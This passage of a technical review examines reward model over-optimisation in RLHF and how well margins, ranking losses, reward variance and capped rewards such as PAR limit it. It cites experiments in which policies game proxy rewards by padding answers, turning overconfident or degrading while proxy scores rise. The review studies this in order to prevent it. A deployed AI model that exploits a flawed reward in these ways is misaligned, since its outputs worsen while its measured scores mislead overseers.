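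They quantify this for the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the true gap between two similar outputs is never more than 0.5, but the proxy gives some of these pairs a gap above 3. The proxy's expected loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 × (σ(3) − σ(0.5))² × share of such pairs

or 0.022 if they make up 10% of all pairs. This excess needn't involve any ranking errors. A margin could push a correctly ranked pair from a gap of 2 to a gap of 4 and cause the same excess loss, which would affect a KL-penalised policy but not best-of-n.

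In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, gradient regularisation gave higher win rates than a KL penalty when GPT judged the outputs. It also helped when a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. In one run without it, the policy's gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge and the share of correct answers collapsed. The theory assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed variation, which text doesn't have. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory doesn't rule out regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. For instance, a proxy that wrongly adds 0.01 per token changes so gradually that similar outputs still get similar scores.

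### When correcting one bias creates another

Developers could remove such a length bonus directly, but the policy may then change in some other undesirable way, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In the experiment where a length penalty made a Llama model overconfident, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty caused the change, because without it the policy's expressed confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, stayed at their original levels. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't fall with the penalty, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the damage.

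This can happen even if confidence has no direct effect on the reward. Suppose hedged answers tend to be longer, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.6 among the reference policy's outputs. Suppose also that both are normally distributed and that the reward falls by 0.5 for each standard deviation of length. With β = 0.5, the best KL-penalised policy's answers are on average one standard deviation shorter than the reference policy's. They are also 0.6 standard deviations more confident, because shorter answers tend to be more confident.

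Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. None of the papers gave enough evidence that its method removed a bias without creating another or lowering true quality. The researchers recommend optimising at least two different reference policies against the corrected reward and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. The gold-reward design partly meets this standard because it scores the optimised policy's own outputs. But a single gold score can fail to reveal a shift from one bias to another if the gold model also gives higher scores to confident answers.

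### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Methods such as DPO have no separate proxy reward model for the policy to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimisation with these methods too. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. Many runs with weak KL constraints did best after only a quarter of the training data.

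Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the results don't favour either formula.

The study also compares three losses on the gap between the two outputs' implied scores. DPO uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss, SLiC a hinge loss with a margin of 1, and IPO a squared loss with a margin of 1. DPO and SLiC over-optimised to a similar degree, while IPO was less prone to it, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. SLiC also has a margin, so a margin alone evidently didn't prevent over-optimisation. IPO may have done better because the squared loss narrows gaps that exceed the margin, which the hinge loss does not.

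IPO produced smaller KL divergences than the other losses at the same β, so some of its apparent robustness comes from optimising the policy less. The result may not carry over to reward models, because their score gaps affect the policy only through later training.

Pairwise accuracy was again a poor predictor of policy quality. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between the implied scores' accuracy on pairs and the quality of the policy's summaries. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Coste and colleagues found something similar with five proxy reward models that were separate from the policy and differed only in their random seed. The proxy with the highest loss on held-out pairs didn't lead to over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did.

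### What a gold model can't represent

The gold-reward design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its training data, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this gap the main limitation of their work. Labellers may choose an output that only appears to do what they asked for, and a gold model trained on their choices will give that output a high score.

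The gold model and the proxy can also share faults, particularly if they come from the same family of language models or were trained on the same preference data. In the earlier example, the policy padded its answers from 100 to 300 tokens while their quality fell by 0.5. If the gold model gave a bonus of 0.004 per token, less than half of the proxy's 0.01, its score would rise by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the experiment would show an improvement even though the answers had become worse.

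Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this problem. They compared the outputs using both the larger T5 reward model and PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data. PaLM 2's comparisons showed more over-optimisation under PPO than the T5 model's did, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew. The T5 evaluator had apparently overestimated the policies because it was trained on the same data as their proxies. Using a different kind of model as the evaluator reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, since two language models may both favour long or confident answers.

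Disagreement between people is also hard to imitate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the output with the higher gold score was always labelled as the preferred one, however small the difference. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, but people disagree more often about close pairs than about clear ones. This matters for testing margins because an offset margin distorts close preferences only when the labels conflict. In some runs, Aouad and colleagues sampled the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives a more realistic test because it makes close pairs noisier than clear ones.

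## Experiments that change the ranking loss and then train a policy

Two groups have changed the ranking loss, trained separate reward models with it and then optimised policies against those models. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared five losses on unfamiliar outputs and trained policies against reward models from two of them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained policies against reward models with and without a margin.

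### Five losses on unfamiliar outputs

Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold model. Their training set of 51,200 rows contained outputs from the 17 language models in UltraFeedback, labelled by ArmoRM's scores. They tested reward models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on four sets, which combined familiar or new prompts with outputs from familiar or new language models. The four new language models included Gemma-2-2B and Mistral 7B.

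Let a be the accepted output's score, r the rejected output's score and g the score gap. The five losses were:

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(g) |
| Hinge | max(0, m − g) |
| Normalised | −log σ(g / √(a² + r²)) |
| Gap-boosting | −log σ(g) − log σ(a) − log σ(−r) |
| Sum-to-zero | −log σ(g) + λ × (average score in the batch)² |

The normalised loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, since tripling both the accepted score a and the rejected score r leaves the fraction unchanged. The fraction can't exceed 1.41, so the loss can't fall below 0.218. The gap-boosting loss adds terms that push the accepted score to be positive and the rejected score to be negative. At scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the plain loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.27 on each, and the extra terms raise this to 0.65.

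The sum-to-zero penalty gave the best agreement with the gold model on all four test sets. Gap-boosting was consistently less accurate than the plain loss, and the normalised loss also did worse. The hinge loss sometimes beat the plain loss on outputs from new language models, where generalisation was hardest. For one model trained with the plain loss, Kendall's τ (the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly) was 0.705 on new prompts but 0.587 when the outputs also came from new language models. If there are no ties, these are accuracies of 85% and 79%.

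Hong and colleagues call a reward model over-optimised if it keeps improving on familiar data while stalling or getting worse on unfamiliar data. This definition describes overfitting, since it doesn't involve a policy.

The poor result for gap-boosting is weaker evidence against margins than it looks. The extra terms widen the gap, but they also require every accepted output to score above zero and every rejected output below zero, whatever the prompt. Two good answers to an easy question would have to fall on opposite sides of zero, as would two bad answers to a hard one. An offset margin doesn't impose this requirement, so it might not do the same harm.

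### Do wider gaps distort the hidden states?

Hong and colleagues blame over-optimisation on the way the plain loss widens gaps. With a linear head of weights W, the gap is

length of W × length of (h_accepted − h_rejected) × cosine of the angle between them

where h is an output's hidden state. The usual random initialisation gives W a length of about 1. In four models, each trained with four random seeds, its length stayed near 1 throughout training. The gap therefore had to grow through changes in the hidden states. The distance between the two hidden states in a pair did increase during training, and it became more variable, with a long tail of large distances. Hong and colleagues argue that the lengths of the hidden states then vary too much, so the reward model becomes overconfident and generalises poorly.

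With the sum-to-zero penalty, the lengths varied less and covered a similar range on familiar and unfamiliar outputs. The paper also compares the effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, in two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The plain model's effective rank was 23.3 on its training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the penalised model's was about 33.5 on both. The paper takes the plain model's higher rank on RM-Bench as a sign that it had overfitted its training data.

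These measurements don't establish the cause. A hidden state's length is a poor predictor of its score, which depends only on its component along W. If W has length 1 and a hidden state of length 92 is at right angles to it, the score is 0. Adding 5 units along W raises the score to 5 but the length only to 92.1. This account also doesn't easily explain why the normalised loss, which removes the incentive to enlarge the scores, did worse than the plain loss. Hong and colleagues conclude that the lengths contain useful information and that training should constrain them only weakly.

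The effect of the sum-to-zero penalty is also unclear. The formula squares the average of all the scores in a batch, so it pushes every score by the same amount and has no direct effect on the gap between any two scores. If one pair scores 6 and −6 and another scores 1 and −1, the average and the penalty are both zero. Over many random batches, the formula mainly discourages giving both outputs for a prompt high scores or both low scores. But the gradient that Hong and colleagues derive from it is proportional to each output's own score, so it would pull the 6 and the −6 towards zero.

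That gradient belongs to a different penalty, on the squares of the individual scores, which would limit the gaps. With λ = 0.01, the loss on a pair with unanimous labels would be lowest at a gap of about 3.9, whereas the plain loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, the improvement came from steadier score levels and doesn't show that limiting gaps helps.

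*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) protects the hidden states differently, by keeping the reward model's language head and continuing to train the model on text generation. The hidden states therefore have to remain useful for both predicting rewards and generating text. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar pairs and reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n and PPO, without any change to the margin.

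### Policies trained with and without the penalty

For their first policy experiment, Hong and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They optimised it against two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one trained with the plain loss and one with the sum-to-zero penalty. They used RLOO, which samples several outputs for each prompt and compares each output's score with the average of the others.

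Each policy's proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward also kept rising with the penalised reward model, but with the plain model it stalled in the second half of training. This was mild over-optimisation, since the gold reward did not collapse. The plain model's policy also drifted by about 7 nats early on before its reward rose much, while the other policy's reward rose more steadily as it drifted.

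A second experiment used 8-billion-parameter reward models, both trained on Skywork preference pairs. GPT-4 judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length:

| Policy | Win rate, % | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2,247 |
| Plain reward model | 8.41 | 2,180 |
| Sum-to-zero reward model | 9.02 | 1,337 |

The 7% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is relative, and the absolute gain is 0.61 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about one point, and the gain could easily be due to chance. The second policy did at least as well with outputs 39% shorter, which suggests that its reward model rewarded length less.

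The reward models' accuracies on RM-Bench fit this explanation. RM-Bench includes plain and elaborate versions of the same answers, and the accepted output has the plainer style in hard pairs and the more elaborate style in easy pairs.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
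| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

At the strongest setting, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on hard pairs and fell by 6.5 points on easy ones, so the overall score barely changed. A reward model that just gave less weight to style would show the same pattern. Hong and colleagues cite evidence from RM-Bench's developers that accuracy on hard pairs is the best predictor of policy quality, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it. The policy in the AlpacaEval test used the middle setting of 0.001, which did not give the largest gain on hard pairs.

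The plain 8-billion-parameter model was Skywork's released model, so other differences in training may have contributed to these results. Hong and colleagues also never trained a policy against the hinge model, although it had sometimes generalised better than the plain model. It was the only one of the five with an explicit margin, so their policy experiments don't test whether a margin reduces over-optimisation.

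### Margins from the votes of ten reward models

Wang and colleagues trained policies against reward models with margins. They first trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with the pairs in a different order. They used a pair's average score gap across the ten models to measure preference strength. When one output refused to reveal a singer's home address and the other offered it, the average gap was 9.16. When the outputs were two similar questions about a running routine, it was 0.003.

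About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average gap: the models scored the rejected output higher on average, even though they had trained on the label. Many of these labels were probably wrong. On validation data, GPT-4's labels matched the original labels for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

The researchers compared the plain loss with four alternatives:

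- They used each pair's average gap as its margin.
- They reversed the labels that looked wrong.
- They reversed those labels and also used the margins.
- They used the margins and softened the labels of pairs with negative average gaps.

The paper's formula puts the margin outside the sigmoid, where it would have no effect on training. The text describes a margin that widens the reward gap for strong preferences, as in Llama 2, so the experiments presumably used the offset loss.

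A negative margin reduces the influence of a suspect label. If the two scores are equal, the gradient of the plain loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.5. A margin of −5.86, the average gap of one mislabelled pair, reduces this to 0.003. But a margin of −0.5 reduces it only to 0.38, so pairs whose average gap across the ten models is slightly negative keep most of their influence.

A soft label treats the recorded winner as probably, not certainly, right. With a 10% chance of error, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Subtracting a margin of 3 from the gap, in both the term for a correct label and the term for a wrong one, raises this to 5.20. The margin still makes strong preferences count for more, but training no longer widens the gap indefinitely. In a test on the 10% of the data with the strongest preferences, margins alone helped only a little,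 while margins and soft labels together worked particularly well.

With the full data, the plain model and the margin-only model reached their highest accuracy on the original validation set after about 4,500 steps, then became less accurate. Their accuracy also fluctuated on validation pairs that GPT-4 had checked. The three models with corrected or softened labels were steadier.

The same division appeared when the researchers trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty. Late in training, KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically with the plain and margin-only reward models. It rose steadily with the other three, and the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, stayed more stable. Two of those three also used margins, so training with margins could be stable once the researchers had dealt with the doubtful labels. This fits the algebra of the offset loss,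 which exaggerates the gap when labels conflict.

The policy experiment doesn't show whether margins reduce over-optimisation, because it has no gold reward and a policy can drift without getting worse. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the final policies' outputs, all four alternatives, including margins alone, clearly beat the plain reward model on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They improved less on ordinary requests for help, where the test used only 100 prompts.

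### When the scores barely vary

Reward gaps that are too narrow are also a problem, because they make the policy learn slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this can happen even when the reward model ranks every output correctly.

Policy-gradient methods increase an output's probability more when its score is further above the policy's average. Suppose a policy produces two outputs with equal probability and has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each. The gradient for the better output's logit is a quarter of the score gap, so it is 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 0.0025 for a gap of 0.01. Both gradients make the better output more likely, but learning starts a hundred times more slowly with the smaller gap.

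Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs for one prompt. In the two-output example, it is a quarter of the squared gap. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to both gold and proxy reward, and to policies that generate text token by token, but it assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

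A second theorem assumes a separate logit for every possible output. It shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the gold reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model can do this because it gives one good output a much higher score than all the others. The theorem is about early progress, before the policy has had time to exploit errors. In best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

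To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models with the plain loss. They varied how many of the prompts had pairs sampled from the initial policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used UltraFeedback outputs for the rest. ArmoRM provided the labels and the gold reward. They also made an artificial reward model that kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between its scores. The table compares three of the trained models with the two that rank perfectly, ArmoRM and the artificial model, with all scores on a common scale.

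| Source of the rewards | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's outputs, % | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on policy's outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback outputs only | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold ranking with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

Training on the compressed scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the increase, with a correlation of 0.94.

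These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them deliberately compressed. Among the five trained models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rose together, so either could explain much of the difference between the models. The compressed model is better evidence because compression changes the spread of the scores without changing their order.

The experiment supports spreading out the scores, but not necessarily using a margin to do it. All five trained models used the plain loss, and differences in their training pairs made the highest variance twice the lowest. Razin and colleagues also removed differences in overall scale, since multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c² without improving the reward model. A margin that stretched all the scores by the same factor would therefore make no difference in this test.

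High variance didn't prevent over-optimisation either. When training against a proxy continued longer, the gold reward levelled off sooner than under direct training and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. In another test, which used publicly released reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training against it raised its own proxy reward the most, but the gold reward didn't rise to match because the model's accuracy was low.

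Two other papers offer theoretical support for spread. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a simple policy-gradient method, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance, and uses this result to choose training prompts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) adds a term to the loss used to train a cost model, to make the predicted costs vary more. Its proof shows only that higher variance raises the upper limit on the policy's gradient, which allows faster learning but doesn't guarantee it.

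### Varying the gaps within a batch

In *RMO*, presented at AAAI, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) used Razin and colleagues' result to argue for wider and more varied score gaps. They trained policies with DPO, without a separate reward model. In one experiment they kept the same preference pairs and changed only how they batched them. A pair's gap was the policy's log-probability for the accepted output minus its log-probability for the rejected output.

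To make the gaps within each batch as varied as possible, they sorted the pairs by gap and dealt them out in turn, like cards, so that every batch received pairs from the whole range. They then swapped pairs between batches whenever this raised the total variance. For comparison, they also made random batches and batches in which the gaps were nearly equal. GPT-4o compared each trained policy with its starting model. The win rates, corrected for length, were:

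| Policy | Similar gaps | Random batches | Varied gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.7 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.7 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.7 | 55.8 | 59.7 |

Varied batches did best for all four policies, but the gains don't closely follow the variance of the gaps within a batch. Compared with random batches, varied batches had only 7% to 8% more variance but raised the win rate by an average of 3.1 points. Batches with similar gaps had about 97% less variance but lowered the win rate by only 1.5 points. The benefit may instead come from distributing the pairs evenly, which makes the batches more alike and so makes the direction of successive training updates more consistent.

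The variance of gaps across a batch is also different from reward variance. If four prompts each have a gap of 1, their gaps have no variance, yet a policy could learn from the difference between the two outputs for each prompt. Ru and colleagues connect the two by noting that the reward variance of a pair is a quarter of its squared gap. This holds if the policy produces only those two outputs, with equal probability, but a real policy may rarely produce either.

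Their test of wider gaps is more relevant to margins. They added λ × σ((median gap − gap)/α) to the DPO loss. This penalty is largest for pairs with gaps below the median and always shrinks as the gap widens. With randomly formed batches, adding it raised the win rate by 1.0 to 2.3 points. When they increased λ from 0 to 3 for Llama-3.2-1B, the gaps widened and pairwise accuracy improved, but the win rate peaked at λ = 2 and then fell.

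*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that larger margins made over-optimisation worse when Pythia-1B was trained with SimPO to summarise Reddit posts. SimPO is a direct method that scores an output by its average log-probability per token and has a fixed margin. The paper suggests that a suitable margin can still help a stronger model on a harder task. Chittepu and colleagues also found that margins without an upper limit could make the DPO loss fluctuate rapidly and explode.

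Widening a reward gap in DPO or SimPO changes the policy directly. With a separate reward model, developers can keep the wide gaps but limit how much reward the policy receives from them.

### Capping the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, do this by passing the score through a sigmoid:

reward = σ(score − reference score)

The reference score is the score of an output from the starting policy for the same prompt. The researchers call the method Preference as Reward (PAR) because the resulting reward is the probability, under the reward model, that the new output beats the reference. They usually average this probability over ten reference outputs, though using one also worked well. Subtracting the reference score also cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

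An output that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and no output can get more than 1. Raising the score from 0 to 1 above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 8 above adds only 0.02. The log-sigmoid rule of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also flattens at high scores, but it has no lower limit, so very bad outputs can receive large negative rewards.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the results with the starting policy. These are AlpacaEval results after one pass, with win rates corrected for length:

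| Reward | Win rate, % | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Standardised score | 0.0 | 3,183 |
| Clipped score | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7 | 1,073 |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 |

With the raw score, the proxy reward kept rising while the policy's answers became almost worthless. Adding a squared penalty to the reward model's training did not prevent this. The clipped score also failed. Its bounds were a running mean plus or minus a running standard deviation, so they could rise with the policy's scores.

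All the methods used a weak KL penalty of 0.005. In separate runs on the raw score, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, as did capping the reward at a fixed value. Some of PAR's advantage may therefore come from making the rewards smaller relative to the KL penalty. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 is linear, yet it came within four points of PAR. Standardising is also linear but leaves a larger spread, and it failed completely.

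The shape of the curve also seems to matter. With a sigmoid shifted to the right, so that the reward rose slowly at first and then abruptly, the policy learned less early on and still hacked the reward later. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly near the starting policy's scores and then levels off.

They also think that bounded rewards help PPO's critic, a second network that predicts future rewards, because large and variable rewards are hard to predict. This fits PAR's smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic. In PPO runs on Anthropic's data, training on the raw score led to collapse with Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but not with Qwen3-4B-Base. PAR made little difference to the best win rate a policy reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping the policy near its best for longer, which makes it easier to stop training before the policy gets worse.

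Language models judged most of these comparisons. For a sample of 200 outputs from PAR training, two of the researchers preferred the policy's output 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. But a cap can't correct a wrong ranking. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that reshaping rewards isn't enough when optimisation is excessive, and that an unreliable reward stays unreliable even if optimisation is limited, so they recommend combining the two methods.

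### Spread among likely outputs and extremes among rare ones

The argument for more spread in rewards and the argument against extreme scores concern different outputs. Reward variance weights each output by how often the current policy produces it, so a rare output hardly affects the variance, even if its score is extreme.

Suppose a policy usually produces one of two equally likely ordinary outputs, which score 0 and 1. Once in a million samples, it produces a worthless output that the reward model scores at 20. The reward variance is 0.2504, compared with 0.25 without the worthless output. But after full optimisation with a KL penalty of β = 1, the policy produces the worthless output 99.6% of the time. If the reward model scored that output at 5 instead, the optimised policy would produce it less than 0.01% of the time, and the reward variance would still be 0.25.

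Changing the overall scale can't meet both goals. Dividing all the scores by ten makes the worthless output harmless, but it also cuts the gap between the ordinary outputs to 0.1 and their variance to 0.0025, which slows learning. PAR avoids most of this trade-off because its curve is steepest near the reference and nearly flat far above it. Once most of the policy's outputs score well above the reference, their rewards become almost equal. For example, scores of 5 and 7 above it give rewards of 0.993 and 0.999. The flat objective that Razin and colleagues warn about at the start of training then limits further optimisation late in training.

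The timing of the results fits this distinction. Razin and colleagues found the clearest benefit of spread in the first few passes, while the gold reward in Hong and colleagues' experiment stalled in the second half. But Hong and colleagues don't report whether their penalty changed the reward variance on the policy's outputs, and Razin and colleagues don't report how their reward models scored rare outputs.

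A margin acts only on the labelled pairs, so it doesn't specifically target either the policy's own outputs or those of other models. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained only on other models' outputs ranked such outputs well, but its rewards for the policy's own outputs had half the variance of those from a reward model trained on the policy's outputs.

In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues noticed that a reward model separates a policy's outputs less clearly as training changes the policy. To address this, their method, MetaRM, samples several outputs per prompt from the changed policy and takes a trial step in the reward model's weights that spreads the outputs' scores apart. It then computes the ordinary ranking loss on the original labelled pairs at the trial weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours updates from the labelled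 pairs that also help to separate the new outputs. MetaRM improved policies over three to four rounds of training on dialogue and summarisation. However, the new outputs have no labels, so the trial step can spread them apart in the wrong order.

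## What developers report from training released models

Most of the policies in the experiments described so far had fewer than ten billion parameters, and most of the judges were other models. Developers of released models train larger policies and have more people checking the outputs. Their reports are harder to learn from because the data, loss and training algorithm usually all change between versions, and developers seldom publish a run in which only one of these changed.

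### How Meta watched for over-optimisation in Llama 2

In 2023, Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model on human feedback. Annotators compared about 1.4 million pairs of outputs from recent versions, in weekly batches. Up to the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, which means fine-tuning the policy on outputs selected by best-of-n. After that it added PPO.

Touvron and colleagues used a weak KL penalty, with β set to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. Because they standardised the scores first, the penalty at β = 0.01 for a policy that has drifted by 10 nats is only a tenth of a standard deviation of score. If the scores were normally distributed, a policy that fully optimised the objective with this β would drift by 5,000 nats. The length of training must therefore have accounted for much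 of the limit on drift. The researchers ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. They still found the penalty useful for stability and for reducing reward hacking.

The researchers checked the reward models by having three annotators rate outputs on a seven-point scale, and the scores agreed well with the ratings overall. As a further precaution against Goodhart's law, they also scored the policies with a second, more general reward model trained on public preference datasets. If a policy were exploiting the main reward model, its scores from the two models should diverge. The researchers had not seen this happen, and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent it.

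This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers give no figures for the comparison and the two reward models were not independent. Meta also trained its helpfulness model partly on public preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 evaluator had the same problem and overestimated policies whose reward models shared its training data.

Other results in the paper suggest that the main reward models somewhat overrated the chat model. Their scores put it ahead of ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from the third version onwards. The lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, although the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. In human comparisons with ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36%, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts differed between these tests, so over-optimisation may explain only part of the drop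 in the lead, or none of it.

Through qualitative analysis, Meta found that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta had fine-tuned it only on outputs from the second version, and fixed the problem by including the best outputs from all earlier versions. Meta describes this as forgetting, which can happen to a policy even when the reward model makes no mistakes.

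### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

Margins raised the accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model by about half a percentage point. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept Llama 2's training objective but removed the margin term, "as we observe diminishing improvements after data scaling". The paper gives no accuracy figures with this statement. It also lists the preference data by percentage rather than count, so it is unclear how much data made the margin unnecessary.

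The claim is plausible. When there are few pairs, a rating such as "significantly better" gives the network information that the label alone doesn't. As the number of pairs grows, the network can learn the strength of a preference even with the plain loss, from how consistently one kind of output is preferred over another.

But another change could also have made the margin less useful. Annotators for Llama 3 still rated each preference on a four-step scale, and Meta trained only on pairs in the top two steps, discarding those rated slightly or marginally better. Under Llama 2's large margins, the remaining pairs would have had margins of 3 and 2, and the discarded pairs margins of 1 and 0, so the filtering removed most of the contrast that the margins had expressed. Discarding pairs also uses preference strength, because it amounts to a scaled loss with a weight of 1 for the top two steps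 and 0 for the others.

Meta also used the reward model differently, sampling 10 to 30 outputs per prompt, selecting the best one and fine-tuning the policy on the selections. It then trained the policy with DPO, and repeated the procedure for six rounds. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Selecting the best of 10 to 30 outputs corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.4 to 2.4 nats. A margin that only stretched the scores wouldn't have changed which output was selected.

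Meta's filtering of fine-tuning data did depend on the level of the scores, because it counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quartile. This compares scores across prompts, although the Bradley-Terry loss allows each prompt's scores to be shifted by an arbitrary constant. Meta found that the reward model often disagreed with Llama 3's own quality ratings, and kept examples that either model marked as high quality.

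### Losses in current reward models and libraries

The plain loss remains the usual choice for reward models that output a single number, and Lambert calls it canonical. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only this loss. They focused on the data instead, keeping 26 million of 40 million public preference pairs. To check the labels, they used human annotators, language models guided by the annotators' decisions, and earlier versions of the reward model.

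The table compares their main 8-billion-parameter model with its predecessor, which used the same loss and a Llama backbone of the same size, and with INF-ORM, the earlier open model with the highest average.

| Benchmark | Skywork 8B, 2024 | INF-ORM 70B, 2024 | Skywork-V2 8B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 49.3 | 54.0 | 86.5 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 70.2 | 80.0 |
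| Average of seven benchmarks | 69.1 | 73.8 | 85.8 |

Changing the data raised the average by 16.7 points, far more than any change of loss achieved in the controlled tests. The gain did not come from quantity alone, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier version of the project did not improve on the starting model. In a test of the first round of curation, human checking raised the average score by 2.3 points, and checking by language models without human guidance raised it by 0.1. Liu and colleagues also trained a version on additional pairs that the checks had rejected, after reversing their labels, and it averaged 88.6. Wrong labels were apparently a larger problem than the shape of the loss.

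The new models also did well in best-of-n on five tasks with checkable answers. Results kept improving as n grew for every model in the series, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Liu and colleagues also compared reward models that other groups had built from Gemma-2-27B with modified losses or designs. None had a higher average score than the original Skywork model, which was trained with the plain loss. The closest scored only 0.2 points lower, and Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to this family of models.

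INF-ORM does use preference strength. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, INF-ORM's developers had GPT-4o rate the strength of each preference and used the scaled loss, multiplying the plain loss by 1 for a slight preference, 3 for a clear one and 10 for a strong one. INF-ORM has more than twice as many parameters as the Gemma models, so its higher average doesn't show that the multipliers helped.

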